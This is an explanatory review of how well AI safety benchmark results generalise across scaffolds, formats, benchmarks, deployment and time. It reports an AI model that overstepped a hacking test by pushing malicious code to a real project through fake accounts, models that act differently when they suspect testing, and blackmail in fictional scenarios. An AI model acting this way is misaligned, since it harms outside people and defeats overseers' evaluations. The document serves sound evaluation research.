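Besides its prompts and scorer, a benchmark also fixes the software around the model and the format of the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) varied both. Its main experiment covers 60,112 scored answers from six leading models of early 2026 on four tests: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set of questions on sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench that checks for both over-refusal and unsafe answers.

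Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first's draft. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results. On average, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, and the other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each.

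Gringras measured the same systems with and without a scaffold on all four tests. Because this experiment measures the effect of changing a system, it is more relevant to safety gains than a comparison of rankings. The table shows how much adding the scaffold changed the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

| Scaffold | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy | XSTest and OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
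| ReAct | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −5.2 |
| Multi-agent | −7.6 | +4.1 | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Map-reduce | −8.3 | −19.3 | +0.2 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent scaffold clearly improved safety on TruthfulQA but reduced it by a larger amount on BBQ. Someone who tested it on only one of these benchmarks would have missed the opposite result on the other, and the average of −0.8 doesn't show either change.

Averages over models also hide large differences between them. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average share of independent answers across the five models tested, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's share from 49% to 32% and raised Llama 4's from 11% to 30%.

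Much of the map-reduce effect seems to come from how it was measured. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, and when a model split up a question, the answer options seldom reached the copies working on the parts. Gringras restored the options for a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models, but none of it in Llama 4. Open questions have no answer options to leave out, so if a company used this scaffold on them, its users might never see this part of the effect.

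A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open versions of matched questions. Models scored safer on the open versions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general knowledge test used as a control, they scored 9.2 points lower on the open versions. A simple program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scorer. The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57% vs. 42%), but less often on open questions (60% vs. 75%).

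Changing the scorer also reversed a finding in one exploratory analysis. DeepSeek's score under a scaffold fell by 14 points when a keyword search for refusals scored the answers, but rose by about 4 points when the judge model scored the same answers.

### Can one average stand for a model's safety?

Developers and customers often want a single figure. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, asks how well an average over the tests someone happened to use would hold up if that person had used other tests of the same sort. For models that all take the same $n_b$ benchmarks through the same $n_s$ scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient is

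$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{n_s n_b}}$$

The numerator, σ²ₘ, is the variance between models in their true average safety. The other terms are the ways in which a model's standing depends on the test:

- σ²ₘₛ is large if models react differently to the scaffolds.
- σ²ₘᵦ is large if models have different strong and weak benchmarks.
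- σ²ₘₛᵦ covers what remains, including sampling error.

Making a benchmark harder for every model by the same amount does not change the differences between models, so this kind of difficulty does not appear in the formula. One of the paper's headline comparisons is that benchmarks explain 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and scaffolds 0.5%. That comparison matters less here because the 15.1% mostly reflects how hard each test is. The order of the models depends on the 1.5% of the variation that comes from overall differences between models and the 1.9% that comes from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks.

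Gringras estimates G at 0.251 for four benchmarks and four ways of running the model (scaffolds), including running it directly. The estimated σ²ₘ is about 0.0007, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The published results imply that σ²ₘᵦ is about 0.007, a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. A model's particular strength or weakness on one benchmark is therefore typically about three times as large as its overall difference from the other models. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51.

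These estimates rest on five models, and the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. If G were 0, a customer could learn nothing from the average about how the models compare on other tests, while at 0.879 the average would be a good guide. The estimate also depends heavily on the data and method used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy questions and 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. It was zero before Gringras excluded about 4% of the records, most of them because the provider had served a different version of Gemini. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the paper as evidence of near-zero generalizability, but the current version neither establishes that nor rules it out.

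The same formula could be applied directly to safety gains, though none of the studies in this section does this. A researcher would apply, say, 20 different safety trainings to one model, measure each training's gain on ten benchmarks, and replace the models in the formula with the trainings. A high G would mean that the training with the largest average gain on these benchmarks would probably also do well on others.

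### Agent benchmarks and small panels

Two studies of agents report even less agreement. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target.

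They summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the k benchmarks and takes S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. For n models without ties,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{k^2(n^3-n)}$$

W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order. If the orders are random, W averages 1 divided by the number of benchmarks, which is 0.25 for four. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results (p = 0.94), which is less agreement than random orders would give on average. Recalculating W from their rounded scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, also below 0.25.

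There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. First, ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could not rank those ten. Second, the AgentDojo results are surprising because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack in it but resisted every attack in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, and they note that four of AgentDojo's five settings rank the models similarly. But the settings would agree equally well if the scores had been accidentally reversed. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would change the conclusion, because reversing that one column raises W to about 0.56. The test needs to be repeated before the result can be treated as settled.

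*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that results from a few models can easily mislead. It compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. Across 18 models, how often a model refused or failed at harmful tasks had almost no correlation with how well it recognised harmless records (rank correlation +0.02). Among the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between caution and good judgement.

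The first result, from seven models, could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval, by a standard approximation, runs from about −0.94 to 0.22. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from their 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Using all 18 models narrows the interval, but it still runs from about −0.45 to 0.48 around a correlation of +0.02. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.2 takes about 100 models, assuming the models are independent. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, however, and leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39 for the 18-model set.

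A small panel of models can still show that rankings can reverse between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. One case is enough to refute the claim that safety benchmarks are interchangeable, but estimating how often reversals happen requires many more models.

A shortage of prompts cannot explain most of these disagreements. When Wang and colleagues randomly split the items of R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six other safety benchmarks and could usually reproduce a benchmark's own ranking with at least 80% fewer prompts by choosing the most informative ones. As with the prediction interval for a sixth benchmark, adding prompts to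 each benchmark would not make results on another benchmark more predictable.

Benchmarks on which nearly every model does well are a further problem. On a set of red-team prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues try to separate such models by giving each a safety level θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which says how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe answer is then

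$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

On this scale, models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% can be almost five units apart, and all 67 models span a range of about five units. The higher rate is only 4.2 points above the lower one, but it means about 98% fewer unsafe answers.

### Should benchmarks of different harms agree?

A benchmark for bias and a benchmark for weapons instructions measure different things, so there may be no reason to expect them to rank models in the same order. Spagliardi and colleagues call the question of validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed" for this reason. Wang and colleagues also expect disagreement and say it does not make any of their benchmarks invalid.

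This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but anyone who accepts it can no longer simply claim that a model is "safer". If harms are separate, a gain on one is little evidence of a gain on the others, so a developer should name the harm that was reduced. A claim about fraud would then require agreement only among the fraud benchmarks, and their correlation was 0.84.

Some further evidence suggests that tests of the same behaviour agree. AgentHarm and StrongREJECT both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm through tool use and StrongREJECT through written answers to disguised requests. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between them across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and includes zero under some assumptions about two models that could not complete AgentHarm.

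But differences in the harms tested cannot explain all of the disagreement. Benchmarks for privacy violations correlate at only 0.29, even though they share a label. The label seems to mean different things in different benchmarks, as "hate speech" did in different datasets. A developer who claims a gain on "privacy" would need to say which requests and answers count.

### Agreement that comes from general capability

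High agreement between safety benchmarks can also mislead. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and co-authors compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. Two benchmarks could then agree because both reward larger and better-trained models, regardless of how those models respond to harmful requests.

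Kearns's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of results on capability benchmarks. The main factor the scores shared appeared to be a proxy for model size. If safety scores share the same factor, we can learn little about refusal training from their agreement across small and large models, because refusal training does not change a model's size.

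The newer evidence on safety is mixed. Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, which combines precision and recall for the unsafe records, but 0.16 for the share of harmless records recognised. F1 is a poor choice here. Slightly more than half of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

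Other outcomes showed no consistent link to capability. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between knowledge and resisting disguised harmful requests was 0.08 among the first 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Capability may therefore account for some safety scores, but it does not account for them in general.

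Low capability can also raise a model's safety score. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries it and fails. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the panel, came first. Making a model worse at using tools could improve its AgentHarm score without changing which tasks it attempts, and the gain would disappear once the model became competent again.

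### A case where the order carried over

In image classification, models can keep the same ranking on a very different dataset, even though accuracy usually falls sharply after even small changes to the data. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years to build better classifiers. In *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a collection of the same scale that was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained well-known ImageNet designs on the new images, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. The size of each design's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two collections.

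This result is encouraging for safety gains because the improvements carried over as well as the ranking. But it differs from the safety studies in two ways that probably matter. Both image collections used the same task and the same score, the share of images labelled correctly, while the safety benchmarks differ in their tasks and in their definitions of "unsafe". The designs also came from years of progress, so many of the differences between them were large, and in the crossed study too, the large differences were the ones that carried over.

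Salaudeen and Hardt also trained each design afresh on the new images. They found that a method's advantage carried over; a classifier already trained on ImageNet would have had no labels for the new categories. A safety benchmark usually tests one finished model, which has to handle new prompts without retraining. The closest counterpart to their experiment would be to write new harmful requests for the school or the bank, repeat two kinds of refusal training on them, and check whether the kind that worked better on the original benchmark works better again.

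## From tests to real use

Newly written harmful requests are still test prompts. In real use, nobody is testing the model, some harms are too rare to show up in a thousand answers, and requests change from month to month. Re-weighting a benchmark result corrects for only some of these differences.

### When the model recognises a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and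 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common this behaviour is by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

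| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The rate fell by almost 60 points from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which would be a very large safety gain. But the newer Claude models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

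If better training made the newer models less willing to attack, much of the gain should hold in real use. But the gain may not carry over if they hold back only when they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

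Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks about 60% of the time, like Mythos 5. For test awareness alone to explain its 0.3% attack rate, it would have to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs. If it recognised fewer, something else must account for part of the fall. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its stated suspicions gives only a lower limit on how often it does so.

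The models' stated reasons for not attacking also don't show whether the results would hold in real use. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but a model that suspected it was being tested might give the same reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so its 0% attack rate might not hold where an attack was easier.

### Why re-weighting cannot remove test awareness

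If testing directly changes a model's answers, the selection node points to the outcome. No set of prompt features is then S-admissible, because the model would answer the same kind of prompt differently in real use.

A model given exactly the same input has the same chance of an unsafe answer in a test as in real use. It can recognise a test only from something in its input, such as an implausible tool result, so if it then behaves differently, it is responding to a different input. In principle, this clue is one more feature to hold fixed when comparing tests with real use. But if every test contains such a clue and real use never does, the two don't overlap, and the tests can't show what the model would do without it.

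A tester could instead record whether the model suspects a test and re-weight the results accordingly. Suspicion resembles the biomarker in the formal theory because changing the model affects it, so each version needs its own weights. There may also be too few runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, 1,000 runs leave only 10.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use if they conclude that their actions have no real consequences. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of the simulated runs, so its rate of 32% is hard to interpret. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident with a simulated internet, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos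 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. A model's answers to questions can therefore be a poor guide to its actions, as the gap between refusals in chat and in tool use also shows. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that the situation isn't real.

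### Separating better training from test awareness

How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less than how that suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. A perfectly invariant model could recognise every test without biasing any result. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, however, it published little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

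To measure this effect, researchers could write each scenario in two versions, one more realistic than the other, assign the versions at random, and run the old and new models on both. If the newer model's attack rate stayed near zero as its suspicion fell, that would favour better training as the explanation. A rise towards 60% would instead favour test awareness.

It is hard to remove enough of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which reports tests on earlier Claude models, a more realistic scaffold removed most of the test awareness that came from the environment, but not the awareness that came from the task itself. An opportunity to do something forbidden can look like a test however realistic the surroundings are. Researchers with access to a model's internals could try to suppress the activity associated with suspicion, though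 this might change other behaviour too.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, its November 2026 model, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as cited in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

Another approach is to test models on requests that nobody wrote as a test. Williams and colleagues did this by replaying ChatGPT conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this to agents, using internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour. Real requests contain no clues left by a test's author, but replaying an agent's work may require simulated tool results, which can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Ordinary traffic also contains few opportunities for the most serious misconduct.

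### How many prompts a rare harm requires

When a harm is rare, even a benchmark with no unsafe answers may say little about it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either p, which is too high, or rp, which is acceptable. The parameter r is the acceptable rate as a share of the higher one, so r = 0.5 means half. After n independent prompts with no harmful answers, the odds that the model has the higher rate are multiplied by

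$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

For a rare harm, reducing these odds to a fraction τ of their original value requires about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

Kaur uses the exact version of this formula to make a table of what a developer may claim after a test with no harmful answers. In the table, r is 0.5 and the columns show the higher rate, p.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
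|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below some limit, with 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the higher rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

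For a tenfold fall in the odds of the higher rate, τ is 0.1 and −ln τ is about 2.30. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000 and r is 0.5, the approximate formula gives 2.30 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 4,600 prompts, almost the same as the exact 4,602. A developer who first thought the two rates equally likely would then give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the lower one. Closer rates take more prompts to tell apart, about 23,000 if r is 0.9. If both rates were ten times lower, the test would need about ten times as many prompts.

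The last row would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. It could support every claim in the table for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, but only the first two at 1 in 1,000. The first claim can always be made, but it may be weak. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

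For one model, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a safety gain that halves an unsafe rate of 1%, if the versions answer separate samples. Running both versions on the same prompts takes fewer. If the change makes some unsafe answers safe and no safe answers unsafe, about 1,350 prompts would be enough with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The tester would need more if any safe answers became unsafe.

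Prompts written from the same template also provide less evidence than independent ones. If a benchmark has 40 templates with 25 prompts each, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, its 1,000 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 290 independent ones.

### Why a larger sample may not help

Re-weighting makes a rare harm easier to measure when the harm is rare because few requests can lead to it. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests asks for weapons instructions, and a model answers 1% of those unsafely. Ordinary traffic would contain, on average, one such failure per 10 million requests. A benchmark of only weapons requests would need just 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, and the developer could then multiply the measured failure rate by the share of such requests in real use to estimate the overall rate. But if the model fails once in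 10 million times on every kind of request, re-weighting doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

Adding more benchmark prompts doesn't show how a model handles kinds of requests that the benchmark lacks. Suppose 5% of a school's harmful requests are of a kind missing from the benchmark, and the rest are just like the benchmark's. If the model gives no unsafe answers to 300 benchmark prompts, the 95% upper limit on its unsafe rate there is about 1%. For the school's harmful requests, the limit is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, because every answer to the missing kind could be unsafe. Testing a thousand times as many prompts, again with no unsafe answers, would lower the benchmark limit to about 0.001%, but the school's limit would still be slightly above 5%. If the benchmark lacked every kind of harmful request that the school receives, it would give no useful limit for the school.

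Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The benchmarks are meant to imitate attacks, however, and may still resemble real ones. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

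Replaying real traffic can supply both the right population and a large sample. OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations across four releases, an average of about 325,000 per release. That is slightly more than the number given in the table for a 95% chance of catching a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. But at that rate the judge has to be extremely accurate, because one that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

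A skilled attempt to make a model produce a harmful answer can provide much more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a team of testers succeeds 90% of the time against models with an elevated risk and 10% against acceptable ones. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful answers. If the team also succeeded 90% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence. Developers therefore need to measure how often a team succeeds against models whose safety is already known. This comparison can mislead if the new model recognises tests more often than those models do.

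### When users and the world change

The claim that a model is safer usually concerns its future use, but benchmark results always come from the past. In *Knowledge Decays*, the political scientist Munger (2019) calls this a problem of temporal validity, a form of external validity about whether findings will hold in the future. One of his examples is censorship, which gave governments more favourable media coverage until enough people had camera phones and internet access. Re-weighting earlier studies could not have predicted this change, because nobody in them had a smartphone.

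Munger distinguishes four situations, based on whether the population changes and whether the effect on each group changes. The right response to a safety gain depends on which situation applies.

| | Same mix of prompts | Changing mix of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same gain on each kind** | Test once | Re-weight using current counts, and test any new kind |
| **Changing gain on each kind** | Repeat the test | Repeat the test on a fresh sample of prompts |

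Re-weighting works only in the top-right cell, and only for kinds of prompt that the benchmark already includes. For example, if more pupils at the school start writing in another language that the benchmark covers, it is enough to update the counts for each kind of prompt, but if they start sending voice messages, which it doesn't cover, someone has to test those.

A model stays the same until someone changes it, so the gain on role-play, for example, can change only if pupils invent new kinds of role-play or the school changes its software.

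Munger considers Pearl and Bareinboim's assumptions "so stringent as to be useless", though he says he may not have understood their method. He also mentions a case where prediction across time and place worked. Researchers used census data from more than 50 combinations of country and year to study how the sex of a family's first two children affects whether the parents have more. Their models generally gave unbiased predictions for other combinations. But the models could not have predicted that the effect would be zero in a country that introduced and strictly enforced a two-child limit.

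Munger recommends more purely descriptive research, which takes fewer resources to keep up to date than experiments. A developer could similarly count the kinds of prompts in use each month and run both versions of the model on any new kind. The developer would need to keep the old version available, because measuring the gain requires comparing the two.

Public benchmarks seem to be updated rarely. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published, because AI developers may train new models on any public prompt. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, although the interviewees generally knew that harmful content changes, as with the recent spread of bad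 advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic.

The developers cited the cost of updating benchmarks and the lack of incentives to do so. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone used it. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common any of this is, especially since Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media.

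### From scores to harm

Even a current test on the right prompts measures a model's answers, not the harm they cause. Safety engineers usually describe risk by how likely an event is and how severe it would be. In their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Only 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations, or social standards. Most (143) tested single exchanges, although harm can also build up over a long conversation. Halving a toxicity score therefore doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users.

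The potential harm from a chatbot also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios involving American teenagers' mental health. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimates are rough and rely on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice.

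In another example, they estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They multiply these figures:

- The model fails on 0.6% of the relevant benchmark prompts.
- About 1% of real requests are of the relevant kind.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action.
- The platform handles 3.6 million requests a year.
- Damages average about $31,600 per case.

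Multiplying the five figures gives about $14,000 a year. If further training cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, the estimate would fall to about $7,000, provided that the model also failed half as often on real requests and the other four figures stayed the same.
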